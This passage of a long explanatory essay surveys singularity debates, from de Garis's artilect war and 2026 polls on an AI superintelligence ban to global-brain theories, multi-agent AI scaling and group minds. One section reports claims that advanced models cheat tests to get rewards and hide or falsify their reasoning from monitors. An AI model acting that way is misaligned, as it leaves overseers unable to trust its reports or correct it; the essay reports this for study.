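The last figure is several times the number of people likely to be alive. The graph also omits China's Taiping Rebellion, which killed perhaps 20 million people in the mid-nineteenth century, and the eight decades since 1945, in which no war has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War. A war with nuclear or engineered biological weapons could kill billions, but that conclusion comes from what the weapons can do, not from a trend.

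De Garis's evidence for two evenly matched camps comes from votes he held after his talks. He asked audiences whether humanity should build "godlike massively intelligent machines" that might decide to wipe it out, and they usually split somewhere between 60/40 and 40/60. These people had chosen to attend a talk on the subject and had just heard him describe artilects. He also noticed that most of them were highly ambivalent, which makes them unlikely to fight a war of extermination over the question.

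### Opinion and law in 2026

Surveys with proper samples give quite different results from these votes. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a September survey of 2,140 US adults with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. In it, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Majorities of both parties thought it was developing too fast, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans holding this view.

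More people want to slow AI down than stop it. In a Quinnipiac University Poll that offered four options, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found a similar preference. A headline in the progressive outlet Common Dreams, *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026), suggests more support for a ban, but that poll appeared about two weeks before the sponsors unveiled the bill, so voters were presumably judging a short description.

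In the Quinnipiac survey, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own, so species dominance is not most people's main worry either. Eighty-six percent supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Terrans would have less need to strike first if they had a majority that large and governments acted on it.

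Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a draft Terran law in September that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first test is far below the level of an artilect, and the machine Kurzweil expects in 2029 would probably meet it. The ban would also block most of his merger, because it would outlaw the superhuman computers he wants to connect to brains. Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years.

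*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) gives the bill little chance in a Republican Congress but notes that employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. One of them, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, said the current path would most likely end in existential catastrophe. Company leaders have also asked for restraint. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that technology executives urged the United Nations to act on the day the bill came out, and *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (Roll Call, 2026) describes calls from industry and government for a pause.

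These companies, which de Garis's scheme would put at the core of the Cosmist camp, are divided internally, as he was himself. For the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen sources. She found that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The sources are anonymous and their fears don't establish how dangerous the models are, but they have direct knowledge of the systems.

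De Garis's forecast looks most plausible on rivalry between states. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that President Trump resisted a slowdown because he feared that China would gain an advantage. De Garis assumes that no agreement between rivals will hold. Sanders and Casar are more hopeful, and their bill would commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence, along with measures such as export controls.

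### Relinquishment or defence

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, met Kurzweil at a conference in 1998, read part of his next book and concluded that Kurzweil was understating the dangers. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics differ from earlier weapons because their products can copy themselves and because small groups could use these technologies with knowledge alone. He proposed relinquishment, which means giving up technologies that are too dangerous and limiting the search for certain kinds of knowledge.

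Joy took his precedent from biological weapons, which the United States gave up unilaterally before the conventions of 1972 and 1993 banned biological and chemical weapons. He accepted that commercial technologies would be harder to police, because inspectors would have to tell forbidden work from legitimate work across whole industries. His example is weaker than he acknowledged, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention, which had no inspection system, and ran a large secret weapons programme anyway.

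Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, shared Joy's fears but rejected his remedy of relinquishment. He argued that a broad ban would deprive patients of new treatments and drive research underground, where the least responsible people would have a monopoly on dangerous skills. He preferred narrow limits, such as a ban on machines that can reproduce in the natural environment. Other self-copying machines would have to get their copying instructions from a secure central server. He also proposed regulators, police surveillance and technical defences against each threat. The philosopher Max More went further in *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*, calling relinquishment a utopian fantasy that would become a dystopia if governments enforced it.

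The argument about research going underground is weaker for leading AI models than for genetics. A biologist may need only a small laboratory, whereas training such a model takes enormous data centres full of chips from a handful of companies, so inspectors would know where to look. But a ban on artilects would become harder to enforce over time. If chips keep improving by 49% a year, the hardware for a given computation will cost a tenth as much in about six years, and better algorithms will reduce the cost further.

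Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that defences can work. He estimated that viruses do damage worth less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefit of computers and networks, because programmers built something like an immune system against them. Joy replied to a similar proposal for nanotechnology that the shield might itself attack the natural world, as an immune system can attack the body. Kurzweil conceded that computer viruses are rarely deadly, but he expected people to respond far more intensely to a threat that was. Neither man's argument deals with the main difference between artilects and viruses. Programmers were always cleverer than the viruses and learned from thousands of small failures, while people facing an artilect would be less intelligent than it and might not get a second chance after a failure.

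Joy quotes Kurzweil as giving humanity "a better than even chance of making it through". A Terran could accept that estimate and still conclude that nobody should take the risk.

### What would keep artilects serving

Machines could also come to rule without a war. Joy reprints a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, that he found in Kurzweil's book, and says he saw some merit in its reasoning despite its author. In Kaczynski's scenario, people hand more decisions to machines as society grows more complex, because the machines decide better. Eventually nobody understands the decisions that keep society running, and turning the machines off would amount to suicide. If people keep control, Kaczynski expects it to lie with a tiny elite that no longer needs anyone else's work.

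Kurzweil accepts part of this, predicting in his 2001 essay that progress will "literally get out of our control" and dispel the illusion that people have a hand "on the plug".

He still expects the machines to serve biological humans, which would be a trivial burden for them. That explains why artilects could serve humans, but not why they would want to. People could spare most mosquitoes with little effort and do not. One possible motive is gratitude. De Garis grants that artilects might respect humans as their parents, but he thinks nobody could be certain of it. According to Joy, Moravec proposed laws requiring the robot industries to be "nice", which would help as long as people could still enforce them.

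Developers would also have to get the artilects' own aims right before the machines surpassed them. Mills describes two obstacles. Developers reward models for passing tests, and more capable models get better at cheating to get the reward. Researchers also say that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or falsified it for the people monitoring them. One researcher warned that if models become smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully". If that is right, a model's good behaviour under observation is weak evidence of how its successors will behave, although some of the insiders believe the problem can be solved.

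Kurzweil's other answer is that people will merge with the machines. Those who become superhuman intelligences themselves would not need a promise that such intelligences will serve humans, but those who refuse to merge, or cannot afford to, would still depend on that promise.

### Work and income

Cheap machine labour could change how income is distributed long before an artilect refused an order. De Garis expected intelligent machines to do most of the work and create great wealth for the whole planet. Kurzweil also expects abundance, with machines meeting people's material needs. Some economists fear that wages will fall, which can happen even amid such abundance.

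The argument that wages will fall starts from the premise that no employer will pay a person more than a machine costs for the same work. If that machine costs $30,000 a year and its price halves every two years, the person can earn at most about $940 a year after ten years.

The usual reply is based on comparative advantage. Even if machines are better at everything, there are only so many of them, so it pays to leave some tasks to people. People could therefore find work, but it might not pay enough to live on. Horses could still pull carts after lorries arrived, but their work no longer covered the cost of their feed.

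Wages of $940 might also be enough if machines made everything correspondingly cheap. The difficulty is whatever machines cannot make more of, such as land. A simple model includes both effects:

Y = N^(2/3) × T^(1/3)

Y is total output, N is the amount of labour, whether human or machine, and T is the fixed supply of land and other natural resources. In a competitive market a worker earns the extra output that one more worker would produce, which here is proportional to (T/N)^(1/3). If machines multiply the supply of labour by 1,000 and the number of people stays the same, output and landowners' income both rise 100-fold, while wages fall to a tenth of their previous level.

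A tax of 0.6% of output would be enough to restore every worker's old income, so Kurzweil is right that looking after people could be very cheap. But the owners of the machines and the land would have to keep paying people whose work they no longer needed. In a passage that Joy quotes, Moravec says that in a completely free market, robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until humans could not afford to live, whereas taxes on those industries could support people "in high style", perhaps for a long while.

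The model leaves out inventions that would raise wages by getting more from the same land. It also assumes that machines can do every job. As long as machines still need people to work with them, adding more machines can make each worker more productive, which is why Nordhaus counted accelerating wages among the signs of an economic singularity.

The US data for 2026 are hard to interpret. Capital's share of income, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated in July as strong evidence of a transformation, is rising, as the model predicts. But Nordhaus had already found it rising in 2015, before AI could have had much effect on it. If machines were now replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour should also be growing unusually fast, and it is not.

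Voters already want the government to act, although economists have not settled the cause. Ortutay and Sanders quote a Minnesota truck driver who can picture self-driving lorries running up and down his motorway day and night. About eight in ten US adults in the same poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said so about protecting workers. People have more power to demand a share of what the machines produce while employers still need their labour.

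## Collective minds: how people and machines could think as one system

Unlike artilects, Heylighen's global brain would include people in the superior intelligence. His *Conceptions of a Global Brain* describes a network that makes decisions, solves problems and discovers ideas, although no person, organisation or machine controls it.

The idea is older than the internet. In 1935 the Belgian Paul Otlet, a founder of information science, imagined machinery that would record everything in the universe as it happened, so that anyone could look it up on their own screen from an armchair. Otlet's machine would mainly have stored and retrieved information, whereas a brain also has to decide what to do.

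### Rules, challenges and traces

In *Towards an Intelligent Network for Matching Offer and Demand*, Heylighen defines a mind as an autonomous system that perceives its situation, compares it with what it wants, acts, and checks the result. The knowledge it needs can be written as if-then rules. For example, seeing a tiger leads to the idea of a predator, which leads to the idea of danger, which leads to running away. Each rule has a strength between 0 and 1. When rules compete, the strongest wins, and rules that succeed grow stronger. In a society, these rules are spread over people, organisations, documents and computer programs.

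No member has all the rules, so members have to pass unsolved problems to one another. Heylighen calls any problem or opportunity that prompts action a challenge. Whoever meets a challenge does what they can and passes on the rest, a process he calls challenge propagation. In one of his examples, you are looking for a date and ask your friend Carl, who knows nobody suitable and asks Lisa, who asks Peter, Tom and Beth. The process is slow when it relies on acquaintances, and it often misses the best person. On the internet, a request can reach strangers at once, and software can send it to those most likely to help.

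People can also coordinate without contacting each other. In stigmergy, a trace that one action leaves in a shared medium prompts the next action. An ant that finds food lays a scent trail on its way home, and other ants follow the trail and reinforce it. Similarly, a stranger who notices a gap in a Wikipedia article can fill it without meeting the earlier writers.

### Hyperlinks that adapt to their users

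A link on the early web changed only when somebody edited the page. Bollen and Heylighen (1996), in *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks*, tested whether visitors' choices alone could reorganise a small web. Its pages were the 150 most frequent English nouns, each linked to every other with a small random initial strength. A visitor saw one noun with its ten strongest links and clicked the word that seemed most closely associated with it.

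Each click changed several strengths. The link that the visitor followed gained 1 point. If the visitor went from A to B and then to C, the link from A to C gained 0.5. In a second experiment, the reverse link from B to A also gained 0.3. Suppose a visitor to the second network goes from "mind" to "idea" to "theory". With invented starting values, the strengths change like this:

| Link | Before | Gain | After |
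|---|---|---|---|
| mind → table | 0.099 | 0 | 0.099 |
| mind → idea | 0.094 | 1 | 1.094 |
| idea → theory | 0.095 | 1 | 1.095 |
| mind → theory | 0.020 | 0.5 | 0.520 |
| idea → mind | 0.030 | 0.3 | 0.330 |
| theory → idea | 0.050 | 0.3 | 0.350 |

"Theory" started so far down the list for "mind" that hardly anyone would have seen it. It is now second, behind "idea", although the visitor never chose it from that page. It will gain a full point each time a later visitor chooses it, but other words will overtake it if visitors ignore it. The smaller bonuses bring new links into view, and visitors then select the good ones.

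More than 600 people took part in each experiment and clicked about ten links on average. The list for "mind" began with random words such as "table", "order" and "party". After 600 clicks across the whole network, "thought", "idea" and "research" were at the top, and after about 2,400 clicks the list barely changed. The second network ended with nine clusters of related words. One contained "century", "day" and "week", and another "building", "office" and "room". But visitors kept drifting into a large cluster of abstract nouns, so words outside it received few clicks and developed poor links. The reverse links reduced this problem but didn't remove it.

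In a follow-up, *A connectionist system to restructure hypertext networks into valid user models*, Bollen and Heylighen replaced the visitors with a program whose associations they knew. The program trained 20 new networks with 3,000 clicks each. The finished networks had an average correlation of 0.82 with the program's associations and 0.79 with each other, so the method recovers a shared set of associations fairly reliably. The two networks that people had trained had a correlation of only 0.58 with each other, but they had different visitors and slightly different rules.

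These results support only the modest claim that the networks came to reflect associations most English speakers already had. A global brain would need to find answers that none of its members had, which neither experiment tested.

### Offer networks

Heylighen applies the same ideas to the economy, using Goertzel's proposal for an offer network, which would match what people want with what others can give, without money. Each offer is a rule of the form A → B, meaning that someone who receives A will give B. Suppose three people enter these rules:

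- Ann: lift to the coast → use of her flat
- Ben: piano lesson → lift to the coast
- Chloe: use of a flat → piano lesson

Ann wants a lift and has a flat. Ben offers lifts but wants a lesson, and Chloe offers lessons but wants a flat. No two of them can trade directly, but a program that starts from Ann's wish can find a loop of trades that gives all three what they want. Computer scientists call this search from a goal back to available resources backward chaining. With more people in the network, more loops become possible.

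Heylighen wants to avoid money because prices don't reflect the needs of people who cannot pay, and because they reduce many kinds of value to one number. He would fill the gaps between loops with free gifts and record each person's contributions as a reputation.

The main practical difficulty is describing every offer precisely enough for software to match it. Heylighen gives the example of a party host who wants live piano music. The network must work out that this requires a pianist and a piano, and then perhaps a truck big enough to carry the piano. He expects a worldwide system to take several decades.

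Kidney exchange shows that the principle can work. Many patients have a relative who is willing to donate a kidney but is not a match, so hospitals arrange loops in which each relative donates to a different patient who is. But this need is easier to specify than almost any other, because everyone wants the same thing and laboratory tests can establish who matches whom.

### The network against one fast machine

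Heylighen (2013), in *Return to Eden?*, claims that superhuman intelligence will be spread across all people and artefacts on the internet rather than contained in one AI system. He expects this within a few decades and compares its powers to divine attributes such as omniscience.

His main reason, in *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), is that intelligence depends on a constant, rich exchange with the outside world. A program that improved itself inside a closed computer would lack this exchange. The paper criticised the philosopher David Chalmers, who had argued that an intelligence explosion is likely unless something prevents it. Chalmers replied in *The Singularity* that if bodies and culture are crucial to intelligence, AI can "simply build them in". Engineers could give a machine a robotic body and put it among other intelligent systems, or simulate its surroundings. This seems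 right, so Heylighen's argument applies only to isolated machines.

A machine with access to the world might still be fast enough to manage without the network. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, distinguishes a mind that is simply faster than ours from a collective one, which is especially good at tasks that people can split into parts. But a sufficiently fast machine could do all the parts itself, one after another. If it thought a million times faster than a person, a one-minute wait for someone's answer would be equivalent to 1.9 years of human thinking time, so it would have good reason to ask people as rarely as possible.

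Such a machine would still need facts that reasoning alone can't establish, such as how patients respond to a new drug. It would depend on people for some of these, but sensors, robots and other programs could supply many of them. Heylighen therefore has a stronger case that intelligence will be distributed than that people will remain an important part of it.

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation rather than better individual brains. Language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate over longer periods than any member could. A Sumerian scribe could keep the grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy. They expect the next leap to come from eight billion people working with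 hundreds of billions of AI agents, and eventually trillions. An agent with a hard problem could copy itself, give the copies different parts of it and combine their results.

Some of their evidence comes from single models. In a study with other colleagues, they found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 simulate debates between different points of view as they work, although their developers had rewarded them only for correct answers. Strengthening this tendency made the models more accurate.

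This finding also supports the opposing view, because it shows that one machine can hold the debate by itself. The historical argument has a similar weakness. Human brains have changed little since the first cities, so better organisation was the only quick way for people to become more capable, but engineers can improve machines themselves as well as how they are organised. A society of minds could also leave people out. Hutter's default scenario in *Can Intelligence Explode?* is a society of agents competing for resources in a virtual world, and ordinary people outside it would soon be unable to follow events there.

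The two possibilities can also combine. Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, argues that a highly capable AI could become the centre of a network of search engines, apps and devices. People would join as nodes that send and receive information, needing only a phone to connect. She thinks this has either happened already or is likely within five to ten years, since a global brain could have hidden capacities that make it hard to detect if it already exists.

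### From markets to teams

Whether a collective mind already exists depends on how unified its members must be. According to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), the economist Glen Weyl believes that collective superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. On that view, even a market might qualify. A team is more unified than a market because its members share an aim, and it may have a measurable ability of its own. Directly linked brains are more closely connected still, since they exchange signals without speech or gestures. The most unified group would be a single subject of experience, with feelings or perceptions of its own.

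A market can work well even when its members are very simple. In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder simulated a market in which programs made random bids and offers, subject only to a rule against trading at a loss. The programs still captured nearly all the possible gains from trade. So a group can solve a problem that none of its members understands. But the market can solve only the problem that its rules define.

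The best-known evidence that teams have an ability of their own is a study of 699 people that Anita Woolley and colleagues published in *Science* in 2010. Groups of two to five people solved puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgements and negotiated. Groups that did well on one kind of task tended to do well on the others, and a single factor explained a little over 40% of the variation in their scores. This factor was only weakly related to the members' average intelligence. Groups scored higher when members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes and shared speaking turns more equally.

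Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta tested these claims in 2017 with 312 people and got very different results. Members' own intelligence explained about 80% of the differences between groups, and equal turn-taking did not help. In the same year, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed earlier data and found little support for a general factor. Woolley and co-authors replied in 2021 with data from 22 studies and 1,356 groups. They found the general factor again, and how well members worked together predicted it better than individual skill did. The factor is probably real, since it appears in so much data, but whether it is independent of individual intelligence is still in doubt. It also measures how well a group performs, and a group could perform well even if all the thinking happened in its members' separate heads.

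### Teams of AI agents

Researchers can control teams of AI agents much more closely than teams of people. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 configurations, using the same instructions, tools and computing budget. The table shows how the best and worst kinds of team differed from a single agent in success rate.

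| Task | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Software engineering | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

Teams did well at financial analysis because agents could investigate different sources at the same time. Making a wall in Minecraft, by contrast, is a short sequence of steps: look up the recipe, move the stone and craft the wall. One team assigned an agent to the recipe, another to the inventory and a third to the crafting, but only the third agent was necessary. Messages between the agents took computing power that a single agent could have used on the problem.

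Adding agents also tended to worsen results once a single agent could complete more than about 45% of the tasks. The study used models from 2025 and earlier, and better models will pass that threshold on more tasks. This favours the single fast machine, but people will also give better models harder problems, where teams may help again.

Copies of one model have a further weakness, which is that they tend to make the same mistakes. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a way to estimate from a small trial how many agents in a team contribute independent evidence. The title refers to an old finding that people pull less hard on a rope as more people join in. A standard statistical formula shows how large the loss can be. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, then N agents provide as much evidence as

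N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.3, ten agents are worth only 2.7, and no number of agents is worth more than 3.3.

Other experiments also found that bigger teams can be worse. Li (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, used teams built on one model and traced their losses to coordination overhead, not just to the difficulty of reading long conversations. In *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026), where agents kept memories from one task to the next, a team of three beat a team of five when the agents ran on one model, and a team of five overtook a team of seven when they ran on another. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) compares these difficulties to those of computer networks, where machines also waste time on messages, hold conflicting information and wait for the slowest one.

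As well as many connections, a global brain would therefore need sensible ways to split problems, checks on the results and members that make different mistakes. The last requirement may be a reason to keep people involved, because their errors may differ from those of AI systems even when they are less accurate on average.

### Brains joined directly

The members of all these groups communicate through words, prices or clicks. In 2019 Linxing Jiang and colleagues at the University of Washington reported an experiment called BrainNet, which connected three people's brains without surgery. The three participants played a game like Tetris, in which someone has to decide whether to rotate a falling block to fill a gap.

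Two players, the senders, could see the whole screen. Each answered yes or no by looking at one of two lights that flashed at different rates. The brain's visual cortex responds at the same rate as the light, so electrodes on the scalp could detect the answer. The third player, the receiver, could not see the gap. A magnetic coil stimulated the receiver's visual cortex strongly enough to make the receiver see a flash of light for a yes, but not for a no. The receiver then chose whether to rotate the block, and the senders had one chance to correct the decision.

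Five groups of three people chose correctly 81.25% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When the experimenters made one sender's messages unreliable, receivers learned to rely more on the other sender's.

Each of the two senders transmitted one bit in each of two rounds, making four bits per turn. Speech carries about 39 bits per second, according to a 2019 study of 17 languages by Christophe Coupé and colleagues. The senders also had to reach a decision and then express it by looking at a light, much as they might have pressed a button. BrainNet showed that a signal can pass from brain to brain, but the players did not share a thought in any richer sense. A link that carried more than speech would probably need implants.

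### Whether a group could have experiences

A network might reason better than any person without feeling anything. Heylighen recounts that the nineteenth-century philosopher Herbert Spencer regarded society as an organism but thought that, unlike an animal, it had no central organ of feeling. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French palaeontologist and Jesuit priest, instead predicted that a "super-consciousness" would emerge as humanity's thoughts became more connected. Heylighen objects that writers in Teilhard's tradition do not explain how it would arise. One of their arguments is that the world will soon have ten billion people, which they say is about the number of neurons in the brain. Heylighen calls this a coarse analogy, and the brain has nearly ten times that many neurons.

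The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel made a more careful argument in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2015). Materialists believe consciousness depends entirely on physical things and how they are organised. Most think rabbits are conscious, and would say the same of intelligent aliens with very different bodies. Schwitzgebel imagines aliens whose thinking organs are spread over detachable limbs and communicate by flashes of light. If these aliens are conscious, a mind can have physically separate parts.

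Schwitzgebel then treats the United States as one large object with people among its parts. It processes enormous amounts of information, monitors itself, describes itself to other countries and responds to threats. A materialist who accepts that the aliens are conscious needs a good reason to deny that the country is too. Schwitzgebel does not insist that it is conscious, and he allows that readers may prefer to doubt materialism.

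Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, offers one reply. It ties a system's consciousness to how integrated the system is, meaning how strongly its parts affect one another as a whole. When two candidates for consciousness overlap, only the more integrated one is conscious. Signals between people are much sparser than signals within a brain, so the theory implies that individual Americans are conscious but the United States is not. Schwitzgebel objects that this rule makes a person's consciousness depend on what larger system the person belongs to. The theory also implies that if links between brains became dense enough to make the joined system more integrated than any of its members, one mind would replace the separate ones.

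The philosopher François Kammerer replied differently, proposing that a group is not conscious if it behaves like a mind only because its members have ideas about the group and act on them. Americans pay taxes and fight wars partly because they think about the United States, so by his principle the country would not be conscious. This reply may be weaker against a global brain. Bollen and Heylighen did not tell the visitors to their network of nouns what the experiment was for, and the network still reorganised itself. If a global brain grew mostly from contributions like these, its members' ideas about it would play little part in how it worked, and Kammerer's principle would give no reason to deny that it was conscious.

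## Freedom, responsibility and power inside a collective mind

The members of a global brain would have experiences whether or not the brain itself did, and its decisions would shape their lives. In *Return to Eden?*, Heylighen predicts that the network will improve those lives by solving enough of humanity's problems to bring abundance and peace. No government or company would need to direct this, because people, markets and software would keep adjusting to one another. Heylighen (2002) acknowledges in *The Global Brain as a New Utopia* that this vision is utopian, and he offers it at a time when utopias are out of fashion.

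### Society as an organism

Writers since Aristotle have compared society to a living body, with the government as its brain and the army as its immune system. Most sociologists gave up the comparison, partly because it seems to turn people into cells that exist for the body's sake, which is how Hitler and Stalin treated their subjects. Heylighen (2007) revives it in *The Global Superorganism*. A superorganism is a living system, such as an ant colony, whose parts are themselves organisms. Heylighen thinks human society is more like a sponge, whose cells can also survive alone.

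Heylighen answers the old objection about tyranny by arguing that a tyrannical society would function badly as an organism. Soviet planners gave orders from the top and learned little about the results, so they could not work out how many shoes people needed. Uniformity would also be inefficient, because a system that faces many kinds of disturbance needs many kinds of response. An ant colony, for example, finds more food when some ants wander off the scent trails. Members would still have to follow common rules, but Heylighen compares these to the traffic code. Drivers give up choosing which side of the road to use, and in return they can travel quickly and safely.

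These are good arguments against a dictator who wants an efficient society, but they give members little protection. The colony benefits from the wandering ant whether or not the ant survives. A network that needs variety has a reason to tolerate useful dissent but not other dissent, and it might one day get that variety more easily from AI agents.

Heylighen also relied on trends he saw in 2007 towards greater freedom, democracy and decentralisation, and he expected closer integration to weaken dictators and corporations. But Freedom House, a Washington organisation that scores political rights and civil liberties, found that in every year from 2006 to 2024, more countries' scores fell than rose. Over the same period, the share of people using the internet rose from under a fifth to about two thirds. The internet's growth did not prevent the decline in freedom, though it may not have caused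 it.

### Which goods need separate selves

The superorganism objection assumes it would be bad for people to lose their separate selves. *In Defence of the Hivemind Society*, by the philosophers Danaher and Petersen, questions this. In their broad sense, a hivemind is any group whose members together form an additional agent that matters morally, and many people already belong to one. In the narrow sense, the members dissolve into the group and no longer matter morally as individuals. Groups can approach this extreme by sharing beliefs and plans, by sharing experiences, or by doing both.

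Danaher and Petersen test the extreme case by imagining a polite version of the Borg, the cyborgs in *Star Trek* who absorb other species by force. The polite Borg let each person choose whether to join. Danaher and Petersen claim only that joining could be a good life, not that everyone should accept. They point out that moral views have changed enormously before, and that Western individualism is fairly recent. They then argue that four recognised goods could survive a merger, or even gain from it.

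One reason to join a collective mind is intimacy. Friends and lovers try to get past each other's outward surface, and shared experience would remove that barrier. An obvious objection is that intimacy needs two people. Danaher and Petersen reply that a partial merger would still leave two. They add that nothing in the wish for closeness requires people to stop short of a complete merger, but a complete merger would leave no other person to be close to.

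Another reason to merge is achievement. Research needs ever larger teams, and it matters more that somebody cures cancer than who does it. This supports merging only if one large mind does better research than many separate ones. The experiments with teams of AI agents give some reason to doubt that it would, because members that think alike tend to make the same mistakes.

They also hope for greater impartiality, since people who no longer distinguish themselves from others cannot favour themselves. But this would hold only inside the group, because a million merged people would still be one agent among others and could treat outsiders as selfishly as any nation does.

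The last good is meaning. A group can discover truths and create beautiful things, and some philosophers think life gains meaning when people become part of something larger. The group might also outlive its members, as companies outlive their founders.

Critics of this view doubt that people can give up individuality so easily. Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian philosopher, argues that whatever a self is, each human body can do only one thing at a time, so the motives inside it have to be combined into a single plan. Tim Christie adds that humans are separate organisms and that our morality rests on this fact. Both allow that technology could change this, and Danaher and Petersen base their reply on that concession. Korsgaard's argument also suggests that linking people's actions matters more than linking their sensations, since by her test people who share sensations but control their own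 bodies remain separate agents, while people whose bodies carry out one joint plan may not.

Danaher and Petersen insist that people must consent before they join. One objection is that nobody can validly consent to this, just as nobody can validly agree to become a slave. Danaher and Petersen answer that a slave keeps a self but loses freedom, whereas a partly merged member could still leave. Full merger is more like voluntary euthanasia, so they advise people to try a milder form first. But if a link can carry desires as well as sensations, a person trying the milder form may be unable to tell whether the wish to go further is their own. A sensible safeguard would be to disconnect people for a while before they decide.

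### Human agency in a network with AI

Schneider argues that people can lose control of their lives even if their brains are not linked. In her Global Brain Argument, people become nodes in a network centred on AI. She argues that anyone scrolling through social media already acts as one, because the software records what holds their attention and uses that record to choose what they see next.

Parts of a larger system usually lose some of their options, an effect called dissolvence. A cell in an animal's body cannot live as freely as a single-celled organism, though the animal can do far more than either. Schneider fears something similar for people. People turn to chatbots for advice and company, although the answers are sometimes false or flattering, and the companies behind the chatbots learn what persuades each user. People may not resist, because no single step seems alarming.

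In *On Becoming a Neuron*, Goertzel (2007) describes the same process with pleasure. He had moved much of his memory into task lists and an online calendar, and did most of his research through exchanges with colleagues, but he felt no less distinctive. He suggests that a neuron in a brain may show more individuality than one floating alone, because it has more to respond to.

Schneider and Goertzel could both be right, because they are discussing different things. A neuron can respond in its own way and still have no control over what the brain does. Goertzel's calendar did not change his goals, whereas Schneider worries about systems that change what people want.

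The evidence that existing networks do this is mixed. During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the algorithmic feeds of thousands of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. Over three months, people spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. Feeds seem to influence attention more easily than beliefs. A chatbot that can answer each user's objections may be more persuasive, so the result only partly allays Schneider's fear.

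### Who answers for a decision nobody made

A group can reach a decision that most of its members reject. Christian List and Philip Pettit discuss cases like the following in their book *Group Agency* (2011). Three people must decide whether to approve a drug, and agree to do so only if it works and is safe.

| Member | Does it work? | Is it safe? | Approve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Yes | Yes | Yes |
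| Bilal | Yes | No | No |
| Carmen | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If they vote on the two questions separately and then apply their rule, the committee approves the drug, even though two of its three members oppose it. Suppose the drug harms patients. Bilal thought it was unsafe, Carmen thought it was useless, and Ada could not have approved it alone. List and Pettit argue that the group itself can be responsible in such cases, and that this does not excuse members for what each of them did.

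The Texas company RealPage sold software that recommended rents to many competing landlords and could apply some recommendations automatically. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, alleging that the software used landlords' private data to help them avoid competing with one another. RealPage replied that its customers were free to reject the recommendations. The government later added several large landlords to the case, so it treated both the operator and the users as answerable. In November 2025 RealPage agreed to a settlement without admitting wrongdoing. Under the settlement, the software may not use competitors' private data when it calculates a rent.

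Personal AI agents that shop and make bookings could create the same problem on a larger scale. If millions of people's agents run on one model, a bias in that model could shift millions of purchases in a day, though no customer chose the result. Vinge listed a similar danger, the outsourcing of moral responsibility, in notes for a 2012 talk on group minds. David Lyreskog, an ethicist writing on a University of Oxford blog, expects technologies for joint thinking to change our basic ideas of agency and responsibility.

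In the rent case, there was a company to sue. Schneider is more worried about rival companies' AI systems interacting and together behaving in ways none of their makers intended. No company or government has authority over the whole system, and even specialists may be unable to tell where one network ends and another begins. Courts could demand records of what each agent did, but if the harm arose by accident from the interaction, the records would not show that anyone had decided to cause it. Governments could instead compensate victims from a common fund without finding anyone at fault. But nobody would then have much reason to prevent the next accident, unless contributions to the fund depended on safety records.

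### Who controls the network

If one company runs the network, victims know whom to hold responsible, but that company gains power over how everyone else thinks. Vinge noted in 2012 that most group minds were already commercial services. He also listed hijacking, infiltration, misinformation and attacks by the police or the military among their weaknesses. One group might secretly run another, and some people might belong to a network without knowing it.

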